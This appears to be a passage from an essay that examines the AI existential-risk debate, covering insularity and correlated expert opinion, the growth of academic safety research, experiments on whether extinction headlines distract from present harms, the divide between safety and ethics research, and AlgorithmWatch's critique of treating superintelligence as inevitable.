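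Navaie looked for signs of outside checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or hostile test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is very small and Navaie classified the papers alone, but the result makes it unlikely that more than about 28% of such papers cite outside checks. Navaie acknowledges that independent replication is also uncommon in the rest of machine learning, so the result does not show that safety research is worse. Navaie argues, however, that safety claims need stronger evidence because a mistake could be irreversible. One of the eight principles Navaie proposes would require researchers to commission at least one independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim.

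### Ten people who trust one source

Insularity matters because agreement is strong evidence only if people reach it separately. Suppose that you see a 10% chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default, and that an expert who studies the question is three times as likely to say so if it is true. By Bayes' rule, one such expert raises your estimate to 25%. Ten experts who worked independently would multiply your starting odds of 1 to 9 by three ten times:

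1/9 × 3¹⁰ = 6,561

That is a probability above 99.9%. But if nine of the ten read the first one's book and believed it, only one person has judged the question, and the probability should stay at 25%.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of *n* people's estimates is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten people are worth about five. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than two. Nobody knows the correlation among people who fear superintelligence, but they share books, forums, funders and sometimes houses, so it is surely well above zero.

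When people learn an argument from the same source, their agreement still adds evidence if they check it. The agreement of ten mathematicians who go through a textbook proof line by line is much better evidence than that of ten who take it on trust, since any of those who checked might have found an error. Members of student groups who skim the readings and adopt the conclusions are closer to the mathematicians who take the proof on trust, as are sceptics who dismiss the danger because a famous scientist does.

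### Internal disagreement and peer review

Defenders of the field reply that its members disagree constantly. Brennan told Religion News Service about going to parties where roughly half the guests believe the others are "driving humanity extinct". In 2026, AI safety leaders' estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power ran from 5% to 95%. Members who simply deferred to Yudkowsky or anyone else would be unlikely to disagree this much. But the guests at Brennan's parties agree that extinction is a real possibility and argue about who is causing it, and people who think the idea is absurd probably don't attend.

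The field has also grown much larger in academia. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. About 97% of them appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, whose reviewers come from well beyond the movements.

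These reviewers, however, have seen very little of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of AI that might be hostile. Academic peer review now covers much of the field's engineering, but the arguments about extinction are still scrutinized mostly by people who read the same forums.

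### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers the editorial and defends taking existential risk seriously now. Some prominent people do openly rank extinction above everything else. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

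*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether talk of existential risk distracts the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. All were in the United States except 1,500 people in the second experiment, who were in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

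Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the main effects of reading about extinction, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
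| Capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the table uses their results corrected for multiple testing. Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

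There is therefore good evidence that extinction headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs, at least in the few minutes after reading them. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments did not measure spending or lawmakers' time, both of which are limited, and could not show how years of such headlines would affect either.

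Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suspect that extinction warnings fail to hold the public's attention. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months after they published the paper, Coxon's thread passed 150 million views. The thread shows that an extinction warning can reach a huge audience, but not whether that audience will still be concerned a year later.

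Effective altruist donors mostly weigh AI risk against malaria, animal welfare and pandemics, so the money they gave to it probably came more from those causes than from research on biased software. Lawmakers are more likely to choose between superintelligence and biased software, because they have limited time for AI. California's SB 53, for example, covers only catastrophes, though Colorado had passed a law aimed mainly at AI discrimination the year before.

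### The divide between safety and ethics research

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI mostly work in the field of AI safety, while those who study its present harms mostly work in AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, and that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields.

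The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. They also did not compare these fields with other pairs of specialties, where researchers presumably write mostly with others in their own specialty too.

In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept a share of between 5% and 7% of all papers. It should have shrunk if safety research were crowding it out. Its share did fall at the general conferences, to 4.2% by 2025. But ethics researchers themselves pay little attention to some of the harms that talk of extinction supposedly displaces, and concern about superintelligence can hardly be the main reason. Only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about labour and 27 about surveillance and policing,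 or 2% in total.

Silva and Oduro argue that safety researchers overlook harm to Black people in particular. They found that 78% of ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety papers. The gap is partly due to their definitions, because they did not count a paper as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk.

Their evidence on race is stronger. No safety paper mentioned Black communities, partly because their definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics. But they also found papers showing that toxic-language filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English. The researchers had presented these as ethics papers, even though safety measures caused the harm. Most AI companies' frameworks for catastrophic risk also set no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. Companies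 may deal with discrimination under other policies, but the teams that design safety tests have little reason to look for it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They think researchers make more progress by working on such shared problems than by attacking one another, ignoring one another or sharing a conference without engaging. Roytburg and Miller suggest one such project, auditing models for bias with the tools that safety researchers use to look inside them.

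### The case against treating superintelligence as inevitable

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argues that the debate starts from a mistaken assumption that superintelligence is coming. Once people assume this, the paper argues, they ask how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should develop it and under what limits. The paper proposes treating AGI as something that policy can promote or avoid.

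This is a good objection to companies that build superintelligence because they think someone will do so anyway, but a poor one to the most pessimistic rationalists. Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 article by Yudkowsky as an example of a pessimist who thinks the technology inevitable, but he writes in its title that "we need to shut it all down", so he evidently thinks it can be stopped.

Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermists can never give present harms comparable weight, because even a 1% chance of affecting endless future generations outweighs everything else. The arithmetic does imply this, but few effective altruists follow it all the way. In the movement's 2024 survey, respondents favored giving slightly more of its resources to people alive now than to longtermist causes. Effective altruists call it "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument before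 it reaches a monstrous conclusion. Brennan defends the practice but admits that it is difficult to find a principled place to stop.

AlgorithmWatch argues that present harms can lead to existential ones. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and unaccountable governments might fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists neglect such routes because they are harder to model than a misaligned machine, but say that confirming this would take more research. If present harms can lead to existential ones in this way, even someone who cares only about preventing extinction has reason to work on discrimination and surveillance now.
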